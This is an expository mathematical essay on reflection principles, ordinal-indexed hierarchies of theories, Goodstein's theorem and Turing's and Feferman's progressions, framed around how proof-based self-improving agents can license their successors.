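Engineers have nevertheless chosen testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 drops the original Gödel machine's requirement for proof. Its coding agent writes modified versions of itself, runs them on benchmark tasks and keeps an archive of variants to build on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces the modifications, but still judges each new version by its scores under a fixed evaluation procedure.

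## Stacks indexed by infinite ordinals, and what each step down costs

An agent at PA+3 has three levels below it, and an agent at PA+10^100 has 10^100. In both cases, someone chose the number before the first agent started. With an infinite starting level, the agents can choose the number later, when they know more about the job.

### Levels above all the finite ones

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff continue the stack with a theory T+ω. For every formula φ(x), it adds to T the axiom

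*for every finite n and every number x, if T+n proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

T+(ω+1) adds uniform reflection for T+ω, T+(ω+2) adds it for T+(ω+1), and so on. In general, the axioms of T+α assert reflection for all levels β below α at once. For finite α, this definition gives the same theories as before.

Most logicians number the infinite levels differently from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, gives the usual definition, in which level ω collects the axioms of all the finite levels. It has reflection for T, for T+1, for T+2 and so on as separate axioms, but not the single sentence asserting reflection for every T+n. It cannot even prove that every T+n is consistent. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so this proof would already exist in some T+k, and T+k would then prove its own consistency. The single sentence first becomes available at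 level ω+1, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's T+ω is level ω+1 in the usual numbering, and their later levels are off by one in the same way. Below, T+ω has their meaning.

Suppose a user will one day set a machine's dial to some number n, and the machine will then build an agent at T+n. An agent at T+ω can approve this machine today, because its axiom covers every n. An agent that has only a separate axiom for each n can approve a successor at level 5 or level 5,000, but not a machine whose level will be set later.

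In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's stack, an agent at level α can build an agent at level β exactly when β is smaller than α. If β is smaller, the parent has the reflection axioms for T+β and can complete the licensing argument. If β is equal or larger, T+β contains T+α, so the parent would be licensing a theory at least as strong as its own, which makes its own theory inconsistent.

The parent must also be able to check that β is smaller. For ordinals below ω² (the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on), it can code each ordinal ω·a + b as the pair (a, b) and compare the first numbers, then the second numbers if the first are equal. Larger ordinals need a more elaborate code, and the choice of code can affect what the theories prove.

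### From ω·2+3 down to 0

Suppose a line of agents runs a power station, and each agent replaces itself with an improved version after a year. The first agent reasons in T+(ω·2+3).

1. The first three delegations require no decision. They lead to ω·2+2, ω·2+1 and ω·2.
2. The agent at ω·2 has to choose some ω+n or a lower level, and it chooses ω+40.
3. The next 40 delegations lead down to ω.
4. The agent at ω must choose a finite number. By now the agents have learned that the station will run for another 500 years, so this one chooses 600 to leave a margin.
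5. The last 600 delegations lead down to 0.

That makes 3 + 1 + 40 + 1 + 600 = 645 delegations. The agents could have chosen larger numbers than 40 and 600, so a descent from ω·2+3 can be arbitrarily long, but it always ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Agents that start at ω·2 have to commit to a finite number twice, once when they leave ω·2 and again when they leave ω. The advantage over starting at PA+10^100 is that a later agent makes the second choice, with more information and perhaps a much better idea of how to describe large numbers. If the first agent starts at ω², it can also choose how many of these choices will follow, because its first delegation leads to some ω·a + b, which leaves a choices.

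An agent at an infinite level, such as ω·2+3, still cannot license an exact copy of itself, just as an agent at a finite level cannot. The infinite level only delays the point at which there is a known limit on how many more successors the agent's line can have.

### Induction past the finite numbers

Each delegation replaces a theory with a weaker one. Logicians also use ordinals to measure the loss of strength, though these are much larger than the ordinals that number the levels.

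The first ordinal above ω², ω³, ω⁴ and so on is ω^ω. The first ordinal above ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all taller towers of ω's is **ε0** (epsilon-zero). Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite name, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + 5, and a simple program can decide which of two names stands for the larger ordinal. We can code these names as numbers, so a formula of PA can use them to refer to infinite ordinals.

*Transfinite induction* up to an ordinal α works much like ordinary induction. If an ordinal has some property whenever all smaller ordinals have it, then every ordinal below α has the property. Otherwise some ordinal would lack it, a smaller one would too, and so on in an infinite descent, which is impossible for ordinals. We write TI(α) for the collection of these axioms, one for each property that the language of PA can express.

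A theory's *proof-theoretic ordinal* is roughly the limit of the ordinals α for which it proves TI(α). Walsh discusses several competing definitions, which often agree in the cases that matter, at least for natural ways of naming ordinals. PA's proof-theoretic ordinal is ε0. Between 1936 and 1943, Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves TI(α) for each α below ε0 but does not prove TI(ε0). He also showed that induction up to ε0, together with very elementary reasoning, is enough to prove PA consistent.

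PA proves induction for ordinals below ε0 by working up the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, one exponent at a time. Suppose an ordinal has property P whenever all smaller ordinals have it. Let α have property P′ if, for every β, whenever all ordinals below β have P, so do all ordinals below β + ω^α. Then an ordinal also has P′ whenever all smaller ordinals have it, and induction up to α for P′ shows that every ordinal below ω^α has P. P′ contains more quantifiers than P, so a proof for a tower of height 100 needs induction for a far more complicated property than a proof for height 3. PA has induction axioms for properties of every finite complexity, but a single proof can use only finitely many of them, so PA proves induction up to each tower without proving it for all towers at once.

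### What one reflection step adds

Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that reflection supplies exactly what is missing. Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, states their theorem as

*PA + RFN(PA) = PA + TI(ε0).*

The left side is PA+1. A simpler case shows how a principle about proofs can amount to a principle about ordinals. *Elementary arithmetic*, or EA, has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but it has induction only for properties with bounded quantifiers. EA + RFN(EA) is the same theory as PA, so PA is itself one level above a weaker theory. To see why reflection yields induction, suppose that 0 has a property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. We can then prove in seventeen steps of pure logic that 17 has it, and EA can prove that such a proof exists for every n. Reflection takes us from "for every n, EA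 proves that n has the property if these assumptions hold" to "for every n, n has the property if these assumptions hold", which is induction.

For each k, Gentzen's method gives a PA proof of transfinite induction up to the tower of ω's of height k. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) notes that we can carry out Gentzen's result inside PA, so PA proves that, for every k, PA proves induction up to the tower of height k. In PA+1, reflection then gives induction up to the tower of height k for every k. Since every ordinal below ε0 lies below some tower, PA+1 proves TI(ε0), transfinite induction up to ε0.

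The other direction is harder. We have to use TI(ε0) to show that whatever PA proves is true. Frittaion sketches the argument for theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and for PA it goes as follows:

1. Take a proof in PA and replace each use of induction with an infinite rule: from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. The proof is now an infinitely wide tree.
2. Remove every detour through a lemma. This makes the tree taller, but its height, measured as an ordinal, stays below ε0.
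3. Without lemmas, every line consists of parts of the final conclusion, so no line is more complex than some fixed limit. PA can define truth up to that limit.
4. Use transfinite induction on the height of the tree to show that every line is true, including the last.

Frittaion also gives a general form of the theorem. If a theory has induction up to α, reflection extends the induction to the next *ε-number* after α. The ε-numbers are the ordinals β for which ω^β = β. The smallest is ε0, and the next, ε1, is the limit of the towers that start from ε0 + 1. PA+2 therefore has TI(ε1), PA+3 has TI(ε2), and so on. Each theory also proves induction up to every ordinal in the next sequence of towers, so the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA+n is ε_n.

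A theorem of Ulf Schmerl confirms this and covers the infinite levels. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) states a version in which α rounds of full uniform reflection over PA match ε_α rounds, over a much weaker base, of reflection restricted to sentences up to some fixed complexity. The match holds only for theorems of that complexity. Schmerl's theorem uses the usual numbering, so the index of each infinite level in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's stack goes up by one.

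| Agent's theory | Level in the usual numbering | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 0 | ε0 |
| PA+1 | 1 | ε1 |
| PA+2 | 2 | ε2 |
| PA+600 | 600 | ε600 |
| PA+ω | ω+1 | ε_(ω+1) |
| PA+(ω·2+3) | ω·2+4 | ε_(ω·2+4) |

An ordinary delegation loses one ε-number, but an agent that steps down from ω to a finite n loses infinitely many. It loses less if it chooses a larger n, which takes almost no extra effort because only a number in the successor's program changes. The agent in the power station had no good reason to choose an n as small as 600.

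Steps that add only a consistency statement are much smaller. Walsh describes a scale, due to Lev Beklemishev, that counts how many rounds of consistency statements over a weak base theory are needed to match a theory's Π1 theorems. On this scale PA has the value ε0 and PA + Con(PA) has ε0·2. A thousand consistency statements over PA bring the value to ε0·1001, which is still far below the ε1 of PA+1. So when a parent needs only its successor's consistency, any finite number of delegations fits between PA+1 and PA. (On the more common scale PA + Con(PA) still has the ordinal ε0, so a chain of theories can descend in consistency strength without descending on that scale.)

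### A theorem that PA+1 proves and PA does not

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about whole numbers that shows what the lost induction can do. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 35 = 2^(2^2+1) + 2 + 1. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in powers of 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with a 4, and subtracting 1 gives the term after that, and the base keeps rising by 1 at each step. Goodstein proved that the sequence always reaches 0.

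Here is the whole sequence that starts from 3. The last column has ω in place of the base.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In the second, 3 becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. The base is now 4, which is larger than 3, so changing it no longer has any effect and the number falls by 1 at each step.

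The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and eventually ends, but only after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, a number with more than 121 million digits.

Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, explains why Goodstein sequences end. Changing the base leaves the ordinal in the last column unchanged, because ω stands for the current base, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The numbers may grow for a very long time, but their ordinals form a descending sequence below ε0, and every such sequence ends. The last column resembles a line of agents. When the sequence leaves ω, it has to drop to a finite number, and the base at that step determines which one.

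For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends. The ordinals for the sequence from 4 start at ω^ω, and PA has induction well beyond that, so it has a short proof that this very long sequence ends. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove that the sequence ends for every starting number. Rathjen also describes a proof of this by Cichon, which shows that the length of the sequence, as a function of the starting number, eventually exceeds every function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

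PA+1 proves the general theorem the same way it proves TI(ε0). PA can prove that, for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends. One reflection axiom then lets PA+1 conclude that, for every m, the sequence from m does end. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) likewise records that, for a closely related fast-growing function, even a weak fragment of PA proves that, for every input, PA proves the function has a value there.

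The lost theorem is closely tied to trust in PA. Suppose the base may increase according to any *primitive recursive* rule, roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose length is set before they start. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that PA proves "all these sequences end" equivalent to "PA is 1-consistent", which means that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. So a successor that reasons in PA and came to accept that all these sequences end would also have to accept that whenever PA proves something will eventually happen, it will.

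According to Rathjen, Goodstein came close to finding this in the 1940s. Goodstein claimed in his original manuscript that number theory could not prove the theorem. Paul Bernays, who refereed it, objected that PA cannot express a statement about arbitrary sequences of bases, and Goodstein removed the claim. He could have kept it by restricting the theorem to primitive recursive sequences.

Other levels lose theorems of the same kind. *Walk with Goodstein* includes weaker versions of the principle that are relevant to fragments of PA with less induction. *Generalizing Goodstein's theorem* (2025) extends the construction to ordinals far larger than any in the table above.

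### What a weaker successor can still do

A successor that reasons in PA can still prove that any particular Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because "the sequence from m reaches 0" is a Σ1 sentence and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. It falls short when it has to approve something for all cases in advance. Suppose a server accepts any number, runs its Goodstein sequence, and rings a bell at the end, and the goal is that every request eventually gets its bell. An agent in PA can approve each request as it arrives, but only the agent in PA+1 can approve the server itself, because that requires a proof that every sequence reaches 0.

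Few practical goals resemble this one. PA can prove that a program always halts if there is an explicit limit on its running time, such as n², 2ⁿ or even a tower of n twos. It would be hard to find a program in ordinary use that halts but that PA can't prove halts. A deadline also removes the problem, because a finite calculation can settle whether "the bell rings within a year" is true. A parent that cares only about bridges, timetables and power stations therefore loses very little by giving up Goodstein's theorem.

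Building other agents is the exception, because an agent in PA has no reflection axioms for PA and so cannot delegate to an equal.

A successor at a lower level can still be faster than its parent. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* remarks that an agent that models its successor naively cannot rule out bad decisions unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent. In a descending stack, the successor is less intelligent only in the sense that it could prove fewer theorems if both agents had unlimited time. It can have faster hardware, better methods of searching for proofs and more knowledge of the world. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* gives the example of an agent that delegates its proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A parent in PA+1 can do this if its subordinates work in PA. If the parent would need a month to find a proof and the successor needs a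 second, the successor is the better agent for nearly every task.

Stepping down to a weaker theory can make proofs much longer, even for theorems that both theories prove. Gödel pointed this out in 1936. Let S be the sentence "PA has no proof of S with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10^(10^100). If PA had such a short proof of S, it would also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts S, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it has a short proof of S. PA also proves S, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols, but its shortest proof has at least a googolplex symbols, so the successor could not find it at any speed.

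The parent can get around this by changing the successor's rule so that it acts on a sentence A if it finds either a PA proof of A or a PA proof that A has a PA proof. A parent in PA+1 can approve this rule because it can apply its reflection axioms twice, first to conclude that A has a PA proof and then that A is true. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, note that the second option yields no theorems that PA lacks, but that the reduction in proof length is not bounded by any function that PA can prove total.

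The new rule deals with Gödel's example. A successor in PA can reason that S either has a short proof or doesn't. If it does, PA proves S. If it doesn't, this can be proved in PA by checking all the short strings, so PA again proves S. The successor has thus shown in a few lines that S has a PA proof.

The parent can let the successor keep part of the lost level by also allowing it to act on A when PA proves that A follows from PA together with some true Π1 sentence. The successor may then rely on Con(PA). If Con(PA) is true, it is a true Π1 sentence and follows from itself. If it is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA can carry out this argument, although it cannot prove Con(PA). A parent in PA+1 can still approve this rule, and the same holds with Πn in place of Π1, for any fixed n. But a result of Mingzhong Cai, given by Kolmakov and Beklemishev, implies that allowing every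 n at once restores all of PA+1, which a parent in PA+1 cannot approve.

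## Turing's ordinal logics: adding consistency statements without end

In the stacks so far, a designer builds a strong theory on top of PA and a line of agents works down from it. Logicians first studied the upward construction, and for a different reason. By Gödel's theorems, a consistent theory T with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. One of them is Con(T), which anyone who accepts T has reason to accept. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), his doctoral dissertation at Princeton under Alonzo Church, Turing proposed adding Con(T) to T, doing the same for the enlarged theory, and continuing past all the finite stages.

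### What Turing hoped to gain

Let T_0 be T, T_1 be T_0 + Con(T_0), T_2 be T_1 + Con(T_1), and so on. The subscript counts the consistency statements added, unlike the n in T+n, which counts reflection principles. T_ω has the axioms of all the finite stages, T_(ω+1) adds Con(T_ω), and the process continues.

If T is sound, every stage is sound. A sound theory is consistent, so its consistency statement is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound theory leaves it sound. A limit stage such as T_ω contains only axioms from earlier stages, so it is sound too.

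Turing wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. No single theory proves every truth of arithmetic, but the theories in such a progression might together prove them all. Mathematicians could then confine the non-mechanical part of their work to judging whether a given expression stands for an ordinal. He also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the smallest ordinal at which it becomes provable.

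Turing had in mind sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", followed by a condition that a program can check, such as "above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2". His base theory was a version of the logic of *Principia Mathematica*, which is much stronger than PA. At each step he also added something slightly stronger than a consistency statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, he added "if this is provable, it is true" for each sentence of that form. Modern accounts usually start from PA and add only consistency statements, and his main theorem holds for both versions.

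### Why a limit stage needs a program

As Walsh points out, the rule "add the consistency statement of the stage before" does not even determine T_(ω+1). Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it has to refer to the axioms of T_ω through a program that lists them. Many programs list these axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that two of them list the same ones. The statement that a program's axioms lead to no contradiction can therefore be stronger for one program than for another.

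The finite stages involve no such choice, because the program for T_(n+1) is always the same simple modification of the program for T_n. At ω, someone has to choose a program that runs through the finite stages. Turing noticed that two such programs give the same axioms at ω but different ones at ω+1, because the new axioms refer to the programs. A theory at an infinite stage therefore depends on a particular description of an ordinal, so Turing needed a system of descriptions. He called any method that assigns a logic to each description an *ordinal logic*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines the term the same way, and requires that a program can carry out the assignment.

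### Kleene's system of notations

Turing wrote in Church's lambda calculus, a formal language for functions. Logicians now use an equivalent system called O, due to Stephen Kleene, in which notations are ordinary numbers. *Truth and Turing* gives a modern definition:

- The number 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α+1, and a comes before suc(a).
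- Suppose the program with number e outputs a notation for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each output comes before the next. Then lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal above all of theirs, and every output comes before lim(e).

If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. We can take suc(a) to be 2^a and lim(e) to be 3^e, with programs numbered from 1. The notations for the ordinals from 0 to 5 are then 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. If program e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, 3^e is a notation for ω. A program that outputs only the notations for 0, 2, 4 and so on has a different number, so it gives a different notation for ω. Each finite ordinal has one notation, but any infinite ordinal that has a notation has infinitely many.

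Whether lim(e) is a genuine notation depends on infinitely many outputs of program e, and Turing proved that no mechanical test can decide this in every case. If such a test existed, a program could use it to list all the genuine notations, then add up the ordinals they stand for to form a notation for an ordinal larger than any of them. That notation would be genuine but missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

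Completeness is possible only because there is no test for genuine notations. If there were, one program could list the theorems from all the genuine notations. Gödel's theorem would then apply to that list, so some truths would be missing from every stage.

Because there is no test for genuine notations, the progression also has to assign a theory to every number, whether or not it is one. PA proves that, for every a and e, T_suc(a) is T_a + Con(T_a) and T_lim(e) combines the theories at the outputs of program e. The theory at a false notation can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T_lim(e) then contains T_suc(lim(e)), which has Con(T_lim(e)) as an axiom. So T_lim(e) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

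### Every true Π1 sentence is provable at ω+1

Turing put this defect to use in his completeness theorem: *for every true Π1 sentence, there is a notation a for the ordinal ω+1 such that T_a proves the sentence.*

His own example was Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved at the time. Let F(n) be the statement that no positive whole numbers x, y and z up to n, and no exponent k from 3 to n, satisfy x^k + y^k = z^k. A computer can check F(n) for any given n, and Fermat's last theorem is the Π1 sentence "for every n, F(n)". The proof uses a program, number e, that does the following on input n:

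1. It checks F(0), F(1) and so on up to F(n).
2. If they all hold, it outputs the notation for n.
3. If any of them fails, it outputs suc(lim(e)).

The program uses its own number e in the third step. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this, much as the diagonal lemma allows a sentence to refer to itself.

Let a be suc(lim(e)). Fermat's last theorem is true, so the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hence lim(e) is a notation for ω, and a is a notation for ω+1. The theory T_a, with PA as its base, proves Fermat's last theorem as follows.

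1. T_lim(e) is consistent. This is an axiom of T_a.
2. Suppose that Fermat's last theorem is false. Then F(m) fails for some m, and on input m the program outputs suc(lim(e)), which is a.
3. T_lim(e) contains the theory at every output of the program, so it contains T_a.
4. T_lim(e) therefore contains the axiom in line 1, which states its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent.
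5. This contradicts line 1, so Fermat's last theorem is true.

PA can carry out lines 2 to 4, including the appeal to Gödel's theorem, so the whole argument is a proof in T_a. The argument uses no algebra and no number theory beyond the definition of F.

The same recipe works mechanically on any Π1 sentence, including false ones. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three positive fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The smallest counterexample, found in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The program for this conjecture outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 422,480, then outputs suc(lim(e)) for every input from 422,481 onwards. The resulting theory proves Euler's conjecture too, but only because it is inconsistent and proves everything.

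### Why the theorem yields no new knowledge

A mathematician in 1939 could have written the Fermat program in a few lines, but could not have known that a was a notation for ω+1 without knowing that Fermat's last theorem was true, which Andrew Wiles proved only in the 1990s. Until then, mathematicians had no more reason to believe the axioms of T_a than to believe the theorem. Turing used Fermat's last theorem to make the same point, and concluded that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value".

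The proof above uses only one consistency statement, about a theory with an odd description. It never uses Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) or any later statement in that series. Franzen (2003), in *Re: Progressions of theories*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, objected to a description of the theorem that gives the impression that the infinitely many consistency statements below ω+1 contribute to the proof.

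The same trick works with a single step from PA. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA while searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. There is no counterexample, so the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. PA can prove that if this list is consistent, Fermat's last theorem is true, because a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 on the list. Adding the list's consistency statement to PA therefore gives a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

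Turing needed ω+1 only because his progression fixes how each finite stage describes its axioms, so the user can first choose a program at a limit stage. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) uses arbitrary computable orderings in place of Kleene's notations and adds uniform reflection at each step. With these changes, Π1 sentences need orderings of length only 2.

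*Busy beavers gone wild* (2009) applies Turing's method to a busy-beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. For each input x, some notation for ω+1 gives a theory that proves the function's value at x. This doesn't make the function computable. The construction starts by writing the true value into the program for the notation, so one must already know the value to know which program to write.

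Iterated consistency can still be useful. If we use the plain program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can see that the notation is genuine. Someone who also believes that PA is sound then has good reason to accept T_(ω+1), which proves things that PA does not. More generally, Franzen says that a theory in the progression belongs to our potential mathematical knowledge if we know that its index is a notation for an ordinal. Turing's theorem gets its generality from notations that we usually don't know to be genuine.

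### Genuine notations and natural ones

A rule excluding the artificial notations would help. Walsh observes that one might hope to prove every true Π1 sentence by iterating consistency along *natural* notations alone, but that nobody can state this as a precise conjecture without defining "natural".

Kreisel found that the same problem arises from orderings of numbers, even without a progression of theories. One such ordering follows the usual order up to the first counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and reverses all the numbers above it. Since there is no counterexample, this is the usual order, of length ω. If there were one, the reversed part would contain an infinite descent. So induction along this ordering implies Fermat's last theorem. With Con(T) in place of Fermat's last theorem, induction along an ordering of length ω proves the consistency of any consistent theory T of the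 usual kind. This is why the ordinal ε0 measures the strength of PA only if we use a standard way of naming the ordinals below it.

In *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) show that requiring orderings to be easy to compute does not help, because a version of Kreisel's ordering takes only slightly more than linear time. They also consider orderings that *finite automata*, machines with a fixed amount of memory, can compare, and conclude that this restriction does not solve the problem either. Logicians agree about particular cases, such as the names for ordinals below ε0, but have no general definition of a natural well-ordering.

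Turing also proved that, for almost any reasonable system of notation, a progression with a meaningful measure of depth cannot be complete. Depth is meaningful only if the progression is *invariant*, meaning that all notations for the same ordinal give the same theorems. He first proved the simpler result that an invariant progression cannot become strictly stronger with every larger ordinal.

Suppose one did. Then some sentence B would be provable at ω^ω + 1 but not at ω^ω or below. Given any sentence of the form "this program halts on every input", run the program on input 1 until it halts, then on input 2, and so on. At each step of the computation, write down a copy of ω^m, where m is the current input, placing the copies end to end. If the program always halts, m grows without limit and the total length is ω^ω. If the program runs forever on some input m, every copy from then on is ω^m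 and the total length is only ω^(m+1). B is therefore provable at the total length plus 1 exactly when the program always halts. A search for proofs of B would confirm every true sentence of this form and no false ones, but an extension of Gödel's theorem shows that no mechanical procedure can do that.

Turing's solution was to fix one notation for a large ordinal and use only the notations that come before it. This gives a sensible measure of depth, but all the theorems it covers belong to a single theory, which is incomplete. Beklemishev and Pakhomov call this the limited version of Turing's program and trace later work by Schmerl and others to it. The scale that assigns ε0 to PA and ε0·2 to PA + Con(PA) works this way.

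### Ingenuity and intuition

Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of two faculties. *Intuition* is the making of spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, which are often but not always right. *Ingenuity* is the arranging of propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. For example, one may simply see that every whole number has a unique factorization into primes. A detailed proof also depends on intuitive judgements, but ones less open to criticism.

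In a formal theory, intuition is needed only to judge that the axioms and rules are valid. Finding proofs then takes ingenuity, or just patience if a program tries all possible proofs in turn. Before Gödel, some people expected that a finite number of rules would replace intuition entirely. Turing accepted that this was impossible and tried to isolate the intuition that remained. In an ordinal logic, a person uses intuition to recognise that a formula stands for an ordinal, and everything else is mechanical.

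Turing wanted an ordinal logic to show clearly which steps use intuition, to put as little strain on intuition as possible and, above all, to leave no reasonable doubt that its results are correct whenever the intuitive steps are correct. The progression built on *Principia Mathematica* did not meet this standard, because he did not know that every theorem about numbers in the base system was true. A progression built on a false theory stays false at every stage, however carefully one chooses the notations. He called it "most unsound" to make the *Principia* progression the foundation for reasoning about logic.

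### What a self-improving agent can use

A designer who believes PA is sound can use Turing's construction to build a stronger starting theory. They choose a notation they can see is genuine, such as a standard one for ω·2 or ε0, and give the first agent the theory at that stage. If the goal is that something never happens, a parent needs to prove only that its successor's theory is consistent. An agent at notation a can then license a successor at any notation before a, because its theory proves the successor's theory consistent.

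Uniform reflection is a better bargain for the designer, since any finite number of consistency statements over PA fits below PA+1.

An agent that already reasons in T is in a much worse position than the designer. The designer built T_1 because they believed that T is sound, and T does not prove this. T can prove "if T is 1-consistent, then so is T + Con(T)". Suppose T is 1-consistent and T + Con(T) proves a Σ1 sentence S. Then T proves "either T is inconsistent or S". This is also a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and since T is consistent, S is true. But T cannot prove that T is 1-consistent, because 1-consistency implies Con(T), which T cannot prove.

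The agent's theory would also need to be more than consistent for the move to be safe. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but has a false axiom, ¬Con(PA). Its consistency statement is true and implies Con(PA), which contradicts that axiom. If an agent with this theory added the consistency statement, its new theory would be inconsistent, and it could then prove that any action serves its goal.

Notations add a second risk at the infinite stages. Suppose an untrusted component offers the agent a program as a notation for ω. The agent runs it on the first 400,000 inputs and gets the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, as it should. If it is the program for Euler's conjecture, the agent moves to an inconsistent theory by accepting it. Further tests would have exposed this particular program, but a counterexample could also be too large for any computer to find. The agent could require a proof that the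 notation is genuine, as *autonomous progressions* do, but that limits how far it can go.

In Turing's terms, a proof-based agent has as much ingenuity as its hardware allows, but each move to a stronger theory requires intuition, the judgement that its present theory is sound. A designer who stays available can make that judgement whenever the agent needs to make such a move, but an agent on its own has only the judgements its designer built into its first axioms.

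## Feferman's progressions: adding soundness statements without end

Turing's completeness theorem covers only Π1 sentences, such as "at no time does the reactor overheat". A goal like "every request eventually gets a reply" is Π2, meaning that it begins with "for every number there is a number such that…" and continues with a condition that a program can check. In general, a Πn sentence has n alternating layers of unbounded quantifiers, starting with "for every", and a Σn sentence has n such layers, starting with "there is". Turing hoped that a progression could also prove every true Π2 sentence, but he could not show it. Solomon Feferman, in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962), found that whether a progression can do so depends on what one adds at each step.

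### Three things to add

Feferman compared three progressions. Each starts from PA and assigns a theory T_a to every notation a in Kleene's system O, with the same limit stages as in Turing's construction. The progressions differ only in what T_suc(a) adds to T_a:

- The consistency progression adds one sentence, Con(T_a).
- The local reflection progression adds, for every sentence A, the axiom "if T_a proves A, then A".
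- The uniform reflection progression adds, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number n, if T_a proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

Each of these additions includes the one before it.

Local reflection is enough to license a successor only if the successor has finitely many possible actions, such as writing one of the 81 pairs in the register example. The parent can then use one local axiom for each action.

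### Where local reflection stops

Over all genuine notations, the consistency and local reflection progressions prove exactly the same sentences. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, states Feferman's result that both prove exactly what follows from PA*, the axioms of PA together with all true Π1 sentences. No program can list the true Π1 sentences, so an agent could not use PA* as a theory, but it is a convenient standard of comparison.

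Turing's theorem shows that the progressions reach all of PA*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof that they go no further. A limit stage only collects the axioms of earlier stages, so we only need to check the successor stages. Suppose PA* proves everything that T_a proves, and take any new axiom "if T_a proves A, then A".

1. If T_a does prove A, then PA* proves A too, and the axiom follows.
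2. If T_a does not prove A, then "no number codes a proof of A in T_a" is a true Π1 sentence. PA* has it as an axiom, so PA* refutes the "if" part of the new axiom, and the axiom again follows.

This argument fails for uniform reflection. PA* still proves "if T_a proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each number n separately, using the first case for some numbers and the second for others. But it may not prove the statement for all n at once.

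One true Π2 sentence that local reflection never proves is "PA is 1-consistent", which means that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. If PA* proved it, the proof would use only finitely many true Π1 sentences, which we can join into one sentence P. So PA + P would prove that PA is 1-consistent. It would also prove that if PA + P is inconsistent, then PA proves not-P. Since not-P is a Σ1 sentence, 1-consistency would make it true, which contradicts P. PA + P would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But PA is sound and P is true, so PA + P is consistent, and PA* cannot prove that PA is 1-consistent.

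However far an agent extended the local reflection progression, it would never learn that whenever PA proves something will eventually happen, it does. Uniform reflection proves this in one step, at PA+1.

This counterexample refutes Turing's hope of proving every true Π2 sentence. It also refutes a broader conjecture that Pakhomov and colleagues attribute to him, that iterated local reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

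### Every arithmetical truth has a notation

With uniform reflection, Turing's broader conjecture is true. Feferman's completeness theorem states that for every true sentence of arithmetic, with any number of quantifiers, there is a notation a in O such that T_a proves the sentence. Feferman also showed that notations for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) are enough.

Different truths need different notations, since no single T_a proves them all.

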